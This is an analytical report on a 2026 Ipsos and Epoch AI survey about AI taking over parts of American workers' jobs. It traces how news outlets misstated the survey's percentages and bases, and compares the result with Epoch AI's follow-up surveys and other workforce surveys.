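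The percentages also count people, whereas labor markets depend on hours. A respondent who has stopped writing the minutes of a monthly meeting would count once under replaced tasks, and one who has started building small programs two days a week would count once under new tasks. The five-point gap would be the same whether the new tasks took ten times as many hours as the replaced ones or a tenth as many.

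"Augmentation" is the more problematic term. Wilkins took the survey to suggest that displacement, meaning less work for humans, was outpacing augmentation, meaning workers becoming more productive with AI. Ipsos measured neither. It asked about new tasks, but people can become more productive without taking on any. Walinski, the Home Depot employee, still answers customers' questions about electrical supplies, presumably faster or better than before. If he regards this as his old task with a new tool, he would answer no to both questions, even though he is a clear case of augmentation in Wilkins's sense.

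Handing a task over to AI can itself make a worker more productive. In Epoch AI's July survey, workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI helped with part of the work, and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. This is a correlation, and people may hand over more of a task when they are in a hurry or when AI does that kind of task well. About one AI-assisted task in six also took longer than before. Still, the result counts somewhat against treating replacement as the opposite of augmentation. The investment banker Tanzi, whose document reviews count as task replacement, is presumably also getting more done.

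Ahn and Carollo summarize a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that separates these effects. In it, a new technology displaces people from tasks they used to do, creates new tasks for them, and raises productivity, which can increase the demand for labor in the tasks that remain. Demand for workers rises or falls depending on which effect is largest. Miailhe compared displacement with the creation of new tasks but left out the productivity effect. For instance, if AI lets an insurer settle claims more cheaply, the insurer might sell more policies and need more people on the phone, even without any new kind of task.

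The framework also partly supports Miailhe. Ahn and Carollo point out that technology may displace existing jobs faster than new ones appear. An early survey would then find replacement ahead, as this one did. The transition could be hard for people in the displaced jobs, even if new work eventually made up for the losses. Because new jobs may come later, an early lead for replacement is poor evidence about the final balance.

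In a supplement to the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, however, which Ahn and Carollo also cite, more firms reported using AI to augment work than to automate tasks fully. "Fully" is a stricter standard than the "parts of your job" in the March question, so the results may not conflict. But Miailhe's ranking seems to depend quite heavily on who is asked and how.

### The policy window

Miailhe said that the policy window is "probably" closing. The survey has little bearing on this claim, since Ipsos did not ask about governments, and Miailhe names no particular policy in the remarks that Wilkins quotes. He presumably means that rules and programs work better if they arrive before employers have settled on how to use AI. A company that has bought the software, rewritten its procedures and left posts vacant will not easily reverse those changes.

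Use of AI was growing fast. Edelman reported that the share of adults who used it nearly every day more than doubled between March and August, so a government retraining program designed around the March figures would have been out of date by the autumn. But if half of the people who used AI for work did so without a service from their employer, as the survey found, many employers had not yet settled on an approach, which suggests there was still time to act.

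The evidence favors Miailhe on whether governments were ready. In *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, which advises the US Department of Labor, the AI governance research organization GovAI describes deep uncertainty about how large the effects will be and how soon they will come. Some economists expect modest effects on employment in the near term, while several leading AI developers and other economists warn that large ones could arrive within one to five years. GovAI sees a risk that disruption will find policymakers unprepared. It also sees a risk that shortages of skilled people will slow AI adoption and economic growth, so a hurried policy that discouraged adoption could also do harm. The federal government's AI Action Plan had directed the department to set up a research hub on AI and the workforce, which suggests that at least some officials recognized the gaps in their knowledge.

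The shortage of data is the most concrete part of the problem. According to Beech, federal data on unemployment, wages and job openings are fragmented, often late and hard to link to one another. Federal surveys on AI often let firms answer only yes or no, and the answers aren't linked to data on what happened to the firms' workers. A firm where one person polishes letters with a chatbot and a firm that has automated its claims department might both answer yes. If AI did begin to restructure the labor market in 2026, officials could have trouble recognizing it for some time.

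This strengthens the case for preparing early but makes it harder to establish that a restructuring was already under way. Miailhe presented the warning as a consequence of the survey, but it would have been just as reasonable without the survey. When large effects might come within a few years and the statistics would be slow to show them, a government has reason to improve its data and plan support for displaced workers, whether 20% or 11% of workers have handed a task to AI.

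## April to June 2026: how other outlets retold the result

Most outlets that covered the survey after 9 April took their numbers from either NBC's article or Epoch AI's report. NBC gave 20% and 15% as shares of full-time workers, while Epoch AI gave 27% and 21% as shares of people who use AI for work. An outlet that printed the 20% figure before Ipsos issued its press release on 13 April had therefore probably read NBC's article, or possibly the topline.

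Small details often show which source an article used. *AI has replaced work for 20% of full-time employees in the U.S*, NBC News Clone's reformatted copy of NBC's article, gives the share of adults who used Microsoft Copilot as 10.5%, while Ipsos printed 11%. NBC also reported that 8% of AI users had used an AI agent in the past week, although the questionnaire asked whether they had ever used one. Both details appear in later articles. NBC mentioned AI use in the previous week as a condition for the task questions only in its subheading, and only for the 15% figure. The outlets that followed NBC left out that condition.

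### The alarmed reading

On the day of NBC's report, The Pink Times' *AI Takes Over 20% of Jobs* retold it in the style of a gossip column, repeating Miailhe's wake-up call and the mistake about agents. The headline referred to whole jobs, but the text mentioned only parts of jobs.

An article on a technology site quoted NBC and mentioned restructuring. According to the article, replacement was outstripping the creation of "new roles", but Ipsos had asked about new tasks. The article also omitted the "probably" from Miailhe's warning that the policy window was closing.

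Futurism's headline, by contrast, was that AI had "Already Replaced Work for 20 Percent of Jobs". A charitable reading is that AI does some of the work in one job out of five, which is roughly what Wilkins reported in the article, with NBC's mistaken base. Readers could at least as easily take the headline to mean that one job in five was gone.

Wilkins uses "displacement" to mean less available work for humans. If that were outpacing augmentation, one would expect shorter hours, fewer vacancies or more applicants for each job, but Ipsos didn't ask about any of these. A bookkeeper who has a chatbot write the weekly report and spends the afternoon chasing overdue invoices has as much work as before, but would still count toward the 20%.

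Wilkins presented the survey as a sign of displacement, but then gave reasons to doubt the idea of AI automation altogether. Wilkins wrote that AI in the workplace was still prone to errors, that Amazon's drive to replace workers was slowing overall productivity, and that the payments company Klarna had to hire people back after an 11-month experiment. Wilkins also cited Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, for the view that the math behind AI-driven unemployment doesn't add up. Wilkins suggested that the better question might be whether AI completes tasks as productively as people do, and said that a growing consensus of experts thought it did not.

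These are reasonable doubts about whether handing work to AI is worthwhile. They have less bearing on whether people had handed it over, since someone can truthfully report that AI now writes the minutes even if the minutes have got worse. Unreliable AI can also put people out of work, at least for a while. If Klarna had to hire people back, it had gone without them until it discovered the problem. Klarna also changed course in 2025, so its experience is weak evidence about the AI systems employers could buy a year later.

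### 20% in the headline, 27% in the first sentence

By 11 April The Hill, a US politics news outlet, had published an article headlined "20 percent say AI has taken over parts of their job". KXAN, a television station in Austin, Texas, also carried it. The article's first sentence instead gave 27%, the figure for people who use AI at work.

Both numbers are right for the groups Ipsos and Epoch AI used, but the headline named no group. Ipsos put the question only to AI users, though a reader who noticed the mismatch would probably guess, wrongly, that 20% was the share of all workers and 27% the share of those who use AI. The Hill probably took the 20% from NBC, since Ipsos had not yet issued its press release. The 27% must have originally come from Epoch AI.

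*Has AI Started Doing Part of Your Job Yet?*, from the radio station 106.3 The Fox, summarized the article and linked to KXAN. It included the 20% only in the link itself, but kept the 27% and added that 68% of the same group had answered no. The station's heading is closer to the question Ipsos asked than almost any of the news headlines.

Political Bytes, a site that calls itself an AI-powered newsroom, reused The Hill's headline for *20 Percent Say AI Has Taken Over Parts of Their Job* (2026). The line below the headline gave 27% as the figure for all employed AI users, but the correct figure was the 20% in the headline. Further down, the article gave the 27% again, this time for employed people who use AI at work. It also described how the left and the right had responded to the survey, but named no one who had responded. It mentioned Senator Elizabeth Warren only in connection with bills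 on AI in the workplace. Readers therefore can't check whether the survey caused any political reaction.

On 14 April, Reid (2026) gave three versions of the result in *Research finds AI has already automated job tasks*: one in five US workers in the headline, 27% of workers in the first sentence, and later 27% of those who had used AI, which would include people without a job. Reid seems to have combined Epoch AI's report with Futurism's article, since Reid quotes Miailhe with the same mistakes in his first name and affiliation that Futurism made.

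Reid also concluded, as few others did, that AI was giving people more work, because nearly half of those with new tasks had reported no automation of their existing ones. But a new task need not make the working week longer, since people can drop or postpone something else. Reid's reasoning would also imply that AI reduced the workload of more people than it increased, since about 16% of AI work users reported only replaced tasks and about 10% reported only new ones.

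For support, Reid cited ActivTrak research on the digital activity of 164,000 workers in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Activity rose in nearly every category. This is better evidence on workload than the survey because it measures behavior over time. But a before-and-after comparison alone can't rule out that people turned to AI because they were getting busier.

CoinGeek, which covers digital currencies, overstated the 27% the most. Its article, published by mid-May, gave the figure as a share of "those surveyed", which would be about 546 of the 2,021 people Ipsos surveyed. The 27% actually represents about 101 people. The article otherwise followed Epoch AI's report closely and quoted its conclusion almost in full, then argued that AI needs a blockchain to work properly, which the survey did not cover.

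### Why the correct base did not catch on

Ipsos's press release of 13 April gave the correct base for the 20%, employed AI users, but this seems to have made little difference. Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026) came out a day later and still gave 20% and 15% as shares of full-time workers. It named Epoch AI as its source, although Epoch AI's report contains neither number. It was otherwise one of the more sober accounts, with no experts or predictions, and it noted that most people used AI only lightly.

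The outlets that started from Epoch AI's report did somewhat better. Epoch AI named the group whenever it gave the 27%, so a journalist who paraphrased closely would usually get it right. NBC's article attributed the 20% to the wrong group from the headline onward, so journalists who paraphrased it closely repeated the mistake. Two trade publications were still printing the mistake in late May, seven weeks after NBC's report.

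### Jobs that change and do not disappear

The Washington Informer was among the first to read the survey as good news for people worried about their jobs. Its article, which was out by 11 April, drew on Epoch AI's report and gave both percentages as shares of the correct group. The Washington Informer concluded that jobs were "being redefined at the task level rather than eliminated outright".

The phrase about the task level comes from Epoch AI, but the newspaper added the words "rather than eliminated outright". It made a similar addition to Epoch AI's conclusion about the wider workforce, writing that the long-term impact would come from small daily changes "rather than a single disruptive moment". The survey had tested neither of these added claims.

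The headline also misstated how many workers use AI on the job. Its second part, as listed in Ground News' *AI burnout looms over more than half of Americans*, was "Half of U.S. Workers Now Using It on the Job". The figure was half of employed AI users, which is about 29% of all workers. Half happens to be close to Gallup's 46% for use at least a few times a year, so even a well-informed reader might not have noticed the error.

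The Washington Informer also reported that use of the chatbot Claude in Washington, D.C., was 3.82 times what one would expect from the city's working-age population. Residents were more likely than other users to ask for help with job searches and résumés, which the newspaper linked partly to layoffs across the federal workforce. AI had not caused those layoffs, but because the capital had both heavy AI use and many people looking for work, one could easily assume that it had.

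Econostrum's *The Real Impact of AI on Work* (2026) followed on 16 April. It is clearly based on NBC's coverage, including the 10.5% for Copilot and the agents used in the past week. The website wrote that AI "isn't just eliminating jobs" but also "reshaping job roles" and creating opportunities. This assumes that AI was eliminating jobs, which the survey had not shown either. The article also reported that "experts" were concerned about a restructuring of the labor market, but cited only Miailhe for this.

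The two trade publications appeared in late May. In HRreview's *One in five workers say AI has replaced parts of their job*, a subheading described everyday tasks as "being reshaped, not replaced entirely". In UC Today, which covers workplace technology, McCann wrote that AI was absorbing smaller components of jobs "rather than replacing entire positions outright". The two articles are worded much alike, and both refer to "elements" of jobs that AI had replaced and "short, routine activities" that people used it for. One probably borrowed from the other, or both from a third, so they hardly count as independent readings. McCann does not mention that the survey took place in the United States.

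The outlets' conclusions depended little on which percentage they used and more on whom they quoted. Wilkins, Reid and Econostrum all cited Miailhe's warning about a restructuring. HRreview and McCann also relied on NBC's interviews, but quoted only Olsson, who had talked about tasks and asked for more research. The Washington Informer's only quotations about the survey came from Epoch AI's report, which raised no alarm.

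HRreview still repeated Miailhe's point that replacement was ahead of augmentation, using the subheading "Automation outpacing new task creation" without indicating that this was an interpretation. McCann went further and expected the gap to widen as companies applied AI to more critical work. That could happen, but a single survey can't show a trend.

### Whether the survey supports the milder reading

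The survey supports part of this. As far as Ipsos knew, everyone who reported that AI had taken over some of their tasks still had a job, so they were describing a change within that job. But Ipsos asked only people in work, so job losses elsewhere would barely have affected the answers.

If 1% of American workers, or about 1.6 million people, had lost their jobs to AI by March, the 20% would have changed by less than one percentage point. The sample would have contained about 13 of them, and Ipsos would have asked the question only of those who had found other work and had used AI that week. The change would have been that small even if all 13 would otherwise have been among the 719 and half of them would have answered yes.

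NBC's article cited an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that AI was eliminating around 16,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs that augmentation had added. Over a year that comes to 192,000 jobs, or 0.12% of roughly 160 million workers. In Ipsos' sample of about 1,280 workers, that would be one or two people. Even if the survey had asked directly about job loss, readers would have learned almost nothing about an effect of this size. HRreview instead cited Goldman Sachs' estimate that AI could automate tasks equivalent to a quarter of working hours. Neither McCann nor Econostrum mentioned the bank.

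Most people's light use of AI is better evidence for the milder reading. HRreview and McCann both pointed out that most people did only one or two tasks with AI on their busiest day, and HRreview inferred that AI was not transforming entire roles. Both wrongly called these people employees. Ipsos had asked all AI users, with or without a job, and included personal use. The inference still seems sound for most respondents, because AI is unlikely to have taken over most of someone's job if they use it for only one or two tasks on a busy day.

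Chatbot use among current staff is a weaker guide to the labor market as a whole, because an employer can leave a vacancy unfilled or buy a system that answers the phone even if its staff don't use chatbots heavily. Epoch AI was more careful in August, when it said that replacing tasks does not necessarily displace workers, which leaves open whether it sometimes does. "Task changes inside continuing jobs" describes the answers better than "labor market restructuring" because it claims less. An outlet that says AI is not eliminating jobs needs evidence from outside the survey.

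Trade publications also read too much into the survey when they advised employers. Half of the people who used AI for work had no AI service from their employer, and HRreview inferred that staff were using AI without clear policies or oversight. But Ipsos had asked who paid for or provided the service, not who had approved it. A company can have strict rules for chatbots and still leave its employees to use the free versions. McCann took the heavier use among people with employer-paid subscriptions as a sign that access determines how deeply workers adopt AI, but Epoch AI had left open whether the subscriptions or the heavier use came first.

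### From parts of jobs to whole jobs

Ipsos had asked about "parts of your job", but NBC's headline said AI had replaced "work" for 20% of full-time employees, and Futurism's said it had replaced work for 20% of jobs. The Pink Times left out "work" and described AI as taking over the jobs themselves. By 11 April, Everhem had published *Why AI Replaced 20 Percent of US Jobs*, which warned companies about what they lose when they replace 20% of their staff. Everhem credited the figure to a survey by the software company Beautiful.ai, apparently after confusing NBC's headline with a poll of managers. Finally, on 16 April, AINewsWire published *Survey Says AI Has Replaced 20% of Full-Time Roles in the US*. The country has about 135 million full-time workers, so this would mean about 27 million jobs.

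These outlets did not necessarily copy from one another, and most of the exaggeration was in the headlines. Below its headline, AINewsWire reported only that 20% of people employed full time said AI now handled "certain aspects of their work". These people were still employed, so AI could hardly have replaced their roles. The next paragraph of the article introduces an AI company and gives its stock symbol. AINewsWire offers publicity to companies that want to reach investors, and a headline that overstates AI's power probably helps with that.

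The main retellings, roughly in order of publication, compare as follows.

| Outlet | Figure | Stated base | Correct base | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkins in Futurism | 20% | Full-time workers | 719 employed AI users | Displacement is ahead, but AI is unreliable |
| The Washington Informer | 27% | Workers who rely on AI for job tasks | 373 AI work users | Jobs are changing, not disappearing |
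| The Hill | 20% in the headline | None | 719 employed AI users | AI has taken over parts of jobs |
| The Hill | 27% in the text | People who use AI at work | 373 AI work users | AI has replaced some daily tasks |
| Reid | 27% | Workers, later AI users | 373 AI work users | AI replaces some tasks and adds others |
| Allwork.Space | 20% | Full-time workers | 719 employed AI users | AI use is widespread but light |
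| Econostrum | 20% | Full-time workers | 719 employed AI users | AI eliminates jobs and creates opportunities |
| AINewsWire | 20% | Full-time roles, then full-time workers | 719 employed AI users | AI has replaced whole roles |
| CoinGeek | 27% | Everyone surveyed | 373 AI work users | AI is a mainstream work tool |
| HRreview | 20% | Full-time workers | 719 employed AI users | Tasks are changing without employers' oversight |
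| McCann in UC Today | 20% | Full-time workers | 719 employed AI users | AI absorbs small parts of jobs |

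## July to December 2026: Epoch AI's follow-up surveys

Ipsos hadn't asked in March how large the replaced "parts" of people's jobs were, so neither Miailhe nor the outlets that read the survey more mildly could tell. Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed KnowledgePanel again on 10–19 July about ten specific tasks, and Epoch AI published the results on 6 August. In July, 20% of respondents said that AI handled work that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The March figure was also 20%, but the July figure was a share of a different group and described other people's work.

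### All workers, ten tasks

The July survey covered workers whether or not they used AI. Of the 1,106 who took part, Ipsos removed three for poor-quality answers. It weighted the results much as it had in March but left out 2024 vote and party identification, which could matter slightly if Democrats and Republicans use AI at different rates. The margin of error is 3.0 percentage points for the full sample and about 2.4 points for the 20% result.

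The ten tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. Epoch AI chose them by employment share, to reflect common knowledge work. For each task, it asked workers whether they used AI, how much of the task AI performed, whether the task now took less time, how much they edited the output, and whether AI had taken over work that used to go to someone else.

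The answers for four of the tasks show how much the base matters.

| Task | Use AI for it, among workers who do the task | AI does most or all of it, among the same workers | AI took over delegated work, among all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing computer systems or software | 57% | 10% | No more than 5.3% |
| Analyzing data | 46% | Under 7% | 7.1% |
| Reading work documents | 39% | Under 7% | 5.7% |
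| Maintaining records | 25% | Under 7% | 5.3% |

Software design had the highest rate of AI use and record-keeping the lowest, yet workers named record-keeping at least as often as software design when Epoch AI asked about delegated work. Both can be true because many jobs involve keeping records but few people design software, so even a large change among software designers adds little to a percentage of all workers.

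The percentages for single tasks are also less certain than the 20%. If 150 of the 1,103 workers designed software, for example, the 57% would have a margin of error of about 8 points, and the 10% would be 15 people.

### How much AI did, and what workers did with the result

Among workers who used AI to design software, about one in six had it do most or all of the work (10% out of 57%). The proportion was even lower for data analysis. This is the best available evidence on the size of the tasks in the March answers, and it suggests that most were small or that the worker still did a good part of them. It is indirect, though, because the July respondents were not the people who had said yes in March, and AI systems had improved in the meantime.

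Workers saved time on 37% of tasks where AI gave partial help and 53% of tasks where it did most or all of the work. AI seldom did most or all of a task, so the overall share of AI-assisted tasks on which workers saved time must be closer to 37%. If AI did most or all of the work in one AI-assisted task out of six, the overall share was about 40%.

These figures are shares of tasks, so someone who uses AI for six tasks counts six times as much as someone who uses it for one. Answers from the same person also tend to be similar, so six answers from one person provide less information than six answers from six people. Epoch AI accounted for this by treating the person as the unit of sampling when it calculated the uncertainty.

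About one in six tasks took longer than before, and that share was roughly the same whether AI did part of the work or nearly all of it. Epoch AI suggests that using AI may slow people down, or that they may be doing more of the task or doing it better. For example, an analyst who used to check three competitors' prices and now checks thirty would report spending more time, despite getting more done. The published percentages also leave out how much time workers gained or lost, so a task that takes five minutes less counts the same as one that takes a day less.

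Workers reported using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, though they left only 6% completely unchanged. They revised 27% more extensively and majorly reworked or mostly redid 5%. Light editing could mean that the output was good, that the task didn't matter much, or that nobody looked closely, so Epoch AI warns against treating the amount of editing as a measure of quality. It also found no consistent relationship between editing and time saved, which is a little surprising because one would expect heavy corrections to use up the time AI had saved.

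The survey also asked people their occupation, but the sample is too small to show which kinds of work had changed most. In a further analysis of who pays for AI at work, Epoch AI divided the 469 workers who had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days into five broad occupational groups. The smallest group had 49 people and a margin of error of up to 14 points. Epoch AI advises readers to look only for large differences between the groups.

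### The two results of "one in five"

The questions behind the two figures differ in almost every respect.

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 719 employed AI users | 1,103 employed adults, with or without AI use |
| Who used to do the work | The respondent | A coworker or contractor of the respondent or their team |
| How much AI now does | Any part of the job | All or nearly all of a task |
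| Which work counts | Anything in the job | Ten knowledge-work tasks |
| Yes answers | 20%, about 144 people | 20%, about 221 people |
| Share of all workers | About 11% | 20% |

An accountant who has a chatbot write her own memos would have said yes in March, but no in July if she had never had anyone else write them. A sales manager who used to send figures to an analyst and now uploads them to a chatbot would have said yes in July, but could truthfully have said no in March because he had never done the analysis himself.

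The July result doesn't confirm the March result. The July figure could still have been 20% if AI had taken over nobody's own tasks, and the March figure could still have been 20% if the July figure had been zero. The two percentages agree by coincidence, and they would differ if both were shares of all workers.

The surveys also don't form a trend, because the question changed between March and July. Comparing the headlines would wrongly suggest that nothing changed in the labor market, and converting both figures to shares of all workers would wrongly suggest that the effect nearly doubled in four months, from 11% to 20%. Adding the two figures to get 31% of workers would also be wrong, because nobody knows how many people would have answered yes to both questions. Epoch AI made none of these comparisons in its August report. The March result it cited there was about how much people used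 AI for work.

The format of the July questions probably also raised the figure. In March, people had to think of an example themselves, whereas in July they could say yes to any of ten tasks. A list helps people remember, but it also gives them more chances to say yes by mistake. If 1% of respondents wrongly said yes to each task, and it was a different 1% every time, about 10% would have wrongly said yes at least once. But careless answers tend to come from the same few people, so the error is probably much smaller.

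Some respondents may have interpreted the July question loosely. If all 221 yes answers came from the 469 people who had used AI for work that week, 47% of those users said that AI had taken over work from a coworker or contractor. In March, only 27% of people who used AI for work said it had taken over any part of their own job. The two groups are defined differently, and a July respondent could say yes because of what the rest of the team did, but the gap is still large.

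The answers on data analysis are the other sign. The 7.1% who reported that AI had taken over delegated analysis are about 78 people. If half of all respondents analyzed data in their job, fewer than 39 of them said that AI did most or all of it. At least half of the 78 would then have done no analysis themselves or had different work in mind in the two answers. A manager might never analyze data, for example, and an analyst might do the difficult work with some help from AI while giving it all the routine work that once went to a freelancer. But some people may instead have overlooked the condition that AI had to do nearly everything.

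### Whose jobs the July result concerns

Even with these doubts, the July result is more relevant to other people's jobs than the March result. People who said yes in July were referring to work that had belonged to someone else, who may have been getting less of it, while those who said yes in March were referring to a job they still had.

How serious that is depends on whether the other person was a contractor or a coworker. A freelancer paid by the report loses income when the reports stop, while a salaried coworker still gets paid and presumably does other work, at least until the employer reviews staffing. Epoch AI's question combined the two, so the 20% could be mostly lost contracts or mostly rearranged duties.

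The percentage also can't be converted into a number of people who lost work. If a team of five stops using its freelance translator, all five might say yes, though only one person has lost a client. But if one publisher stops using thirty freelancers, the survey may record a single yes. Some of the contractors would also live outside the United States, so their losses would not appear in American employment data.

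The July question can also undercount the jobs lost to AI. If a growing company gives AI the work for which it would otherwise have hired an assistant, its staff would answer no because they never delegated that work to anyone. Yet there is one job fewer than there would have been. The question is therefore better at detecting work that AI took from existing coworkers and contractors than hiring that never happened.

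### How the July result was read

Epoch AI's title, *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of other humans*, makes delegation sound like the respondent's own decision, although the question also covered work that the respondent's team had handed out. In the text, Epoch AI called the finding "task-level substitution" and cautioned that this need not mean displacement. The caution is fair, because a coworker who no longer prepares the monthly figures may be fully occupied with something else.

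Epoch AI drew a slightly bolder conclusion, writing that its findings pointed to tasks moving between people and AI "rather than the wholesale automation of jobs". The results on AI's share of the work support this for the jobs in the sample, since AI can hardly have automated a whole job if it rarely does a whole task. But the July survey also left out people who had lost a job and not found another, so the objection to the Washington Informer's similar conclusion applies here too.

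Surveying all workers made NBC's mistake about the base harder to repeat. The consulting firm Renascence, for example, correctly wrote "one in five employed Americans" in *AI Task Delegation* (2026), a short news brief of 16 August.

The brief's headline, that one in five US workers "bypass colleagues", left out the contractors and wrongly suggested that workers were avoiding people they should have consulted. The brief then stated that these workers typically accepted AI's output with little or no editing, but the survey's result on editing covers all AI-assisted tasks, not just the work that used to go to other people. Renascence also wrote that employees were largely trusting the output as it was, when they had changed nearly all of it at least a little.

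Renascence concluded from this that AI was replacing informal review by colleagues and that employers had not decided how much checking AI's work needs. This is a sensible worry for an employer, since nobody may now notice the errors that an analyst used to notice in the figures a manager sent over. But the results Epoch AI reported don't cover peer review or employers' rules, so the brief's warning about "an unmanaged shift in quality control" is Renascence's own guess. The firm sells advice on how to organize such work.

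### The monthly tracker

In October, Epoch AI started a monthly tracker, in which it plans to repeat the same core questions every wave. It surveyed 2,015 adults on 9–11 October about how they felt about AI and how they used it in daily life and at work. It put some questions to all employed adults, some to everyone who had used an AI service in the past seven days, and some only to people who met both conditions. Results for all employed adults are already shares of workers, so they don't need the conversion that the March figures do. Results for the group that met both conditions could be misread as shares of all workers, as the 20% could.

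The October questionnaire defined its terms more precisely. An "AI service" meant a generative AI product for consumers, such as ChatGPT or Claude, so a telephone system that replaces part of a receptionist's job would clearly not count. "Work" meant anything done to earn money, including freelance jobs and informal businesses. But employment status still came from Ipsos' panel profile. A retired teacher who uses a chatbot to write advertisements for furniture she restores and sells would be using AI for work, but she would not get the questions for employed adults if her profile listed her as retired.

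Changes in wording make it harder to compare the October survey with the earlier ones. Epoch AI now asks about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", which some people may have understood as the last calendar week. It also asks one overall question about who paid for the AI services used at work, instead of a separate question for each service. A worker with Copilot from their employer and a personal ChatGPT subscription might have reported both before and only the main one now, so the new question could explain part of any change in the share of workers who get AI from their employer.

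The scale for days of use now ends at "5 or more days". The tracker therefore can't continue the series that Edelman reported on people who used AI at least six days a week, because it puts those who use AI on five days in the same category as those who use it every day. (Edelman's August figure covers all adults, so it can't come from the employed sample alone, even though Ipsos titled its release on the July survey "August 2026 poll".)

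In its notes on the October wave, Epoch AI lists the changes to existing questions but doesn't mention task replacement, so it is unclear whether the survey repeated the two March questions about replaced and new tasks. Even identical questions would now reach a slightly different group, because the new wording about the past seven days helps determine who counts as an AI user.

Testing Miailhe's claim about speed would require asking both questions in several waves, and the changes would have to be fairly large to be detected. With about 719 employed AI users in each of two waves, the margin of error for a change from 20% is roughly 4 points, so an increase to 22% from one month to the next could easily be chance. Combining three months of answers for each period compared would reduce the margin to about 2.4 points.

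Growth in the number of AI users would also make the trend misleading, because the published figure is a share of AI users rather than of all workers. Suppose that 75% of workers used AI in a later wave, up from about 56% in March, and that the newcomers used it lightly, so that only 18% of users said yes. The published figure would fall by two points, while the share of all workers affected would rise from about 11% to 13.5%. Epoch AI could avoid this by asking all employed adults the question, as it did in July with the question about delegated work.

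In early December, the October survey was still the current wave on Epoch AI's polling page. On 1 December, Epoch AI corrected its notes about the fake AI service on its list. It had written that nobody selected the service in October, but before delivering the data, Ipsos removes anyone who selects it. The correction didn't change the results, but it means readers can't tell how many people Ipsos removed in October, whereas they could tell that 25 were removed in March.

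## Spring to autumn 2026: what other surveys of workers found

Gallup, the Census Bureau, researchers at two Federal Reserve banks and several other groups also surveyed American workers about AI around the same time. None repeated the March question about parts of a job that AI now does, so their results can't confirm the estimate of about 11% of all workers. They asked how often people used AI, how much time it saved and how they thought it was affecting their jobs. If AI were restructuring the labor market, some of these answers should show bigger changes than workers giving a few tasks to a chatbot.

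### Who used AI, and how often

Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees on 4–19 February, two weeks before Ipsos ran Epoch AI's survey. Kemp reported in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 13% used AI daily, 28% at least a few times a week and 50% at least a few times a year. Respondents chose from seven answers ranging from "daily" to "never", and the margin of error was 0.9 points, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). Kemp reported in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that the same three shares were 15%, 30% and 52% in the second quarter.

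The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reported a slightly higher figure from its March household survey. The survey asked about 11 tasks, and 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of them. They had most often used it to search for information or technical help (37%), followed by writing and generating ideas (32% each). The bureau's examples of AI included voice recognition and virtual agents, so a nurse who dictates notes to a computer could count as a user. Of these users, 30% had not used AI at work in the past week, while 24% had used it every day that week. Those daily users were 13% of all workers, the same as Gallup's figure for daily use in February.

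In June, Ipsos polled its KnowledgePanel again, this time for the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive policy organization. In Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey*, 17% of the 1,309 employed respondents used AI daily, and 29% used it at least a few times a week. While 36% answered "never", about 62% used AI at work at least "rarely". SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, asked a simpler question in March and April and got a much lower figure. In SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace*, 41% of 5,875 workers used AI for work.

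The surveys differ by about 20 points on whether people use AI at work at all, but they nearly agree on frequent use, because the wording of the question matters less for people who use it every week. In *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, Chalfant (2026) cites a study by Gallup and two other organizations that put use at least weekly at 28%.

How pollsters find respondents also seems to affect the results. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reported that 45% of workers in a large summer survey by Northeastern University used AI for work at least once a month. In Ipsos' June poll, the figure was 39%. The Northeastern researchers used a non-random online sample, which may explain their higher figure.

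The share of workers who use AI often roughly limits the share who could have given it part of their job. If everyone in the 11% was among the 28% who used AI at least a few times a week, about two in five of those frequent users had given AI part of their job, which is plausible. If 20% of all workers had done so, as NBC reported, the figure would have been about seven in ten.

### Many tasks, but a minority of workers in each

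A worker who uses AI may use it for one task or for nearly all of them. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured AI use task by task in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a St. Louis Fed working paper. They surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, using the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64.

Each worker first gave an occupation. The survey then showed the ten most important tasks for that occupation in O*NET, the database from which Epoch AI also took its ten tasks in July. Workers selected the tasks they did, 4.7 on average. Workers who used generative AI for their job also selected the tasks it regularly helped them with. The survey defined generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The adoption rate of a task is the number of workers who use AI for it divided by the number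 who do it.

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 40% of tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% had rates above 50%. The highest rate was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Some occupations had higher rates than any task, such as 87% for computer and information research scientists, because people in the same occupation use AI for different tasks.

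These rates are higher than Epoch AI's for similar tasks. For data analysis, Bick and colleagues found about 58% and Epoch AI 46%. Epoch AI asked all its respondents about the same ten tasks, so a shop manager who looks over the weekly sales would count as someone who analyzes data. Bick and colleagues would have shown that task only to people in occupations where it was among the most important tasks.

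The paper also explains why adoption rates matter for the economy. If ω is a task's share of all work, a is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and g is those users' productivity gain, the total gain is the sum of ω × a × g over all tasks. For example, if a task makes up 2% of all work, 40% of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 25% more productive, that adds 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 0.2%, to total output. When a is low for most tasks, even large gains for individual users add little to the total. The formula leaves out displacement, and respondents to the survey reported only whether AI "helps", so a high adoption rate does not mean that AI is replacing workers at a task.

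In most tasks, fewer than one worker in five used AI, which is evidence that employers had not yet gone far in restructuring work around it. An employer that had reorganized a task around AI would normally want everyone to do it that way. Some employers might have done so even where the average was low. A rate of 40%, for example, could mean that four in ten workers use AI at every company, or that everyone uses it at four in ten companies. The first seems closer to the truth, because people with more experience of AI used it for more of their tasks than less experienced people doing similar work, though that experience might itself depend on the employer.

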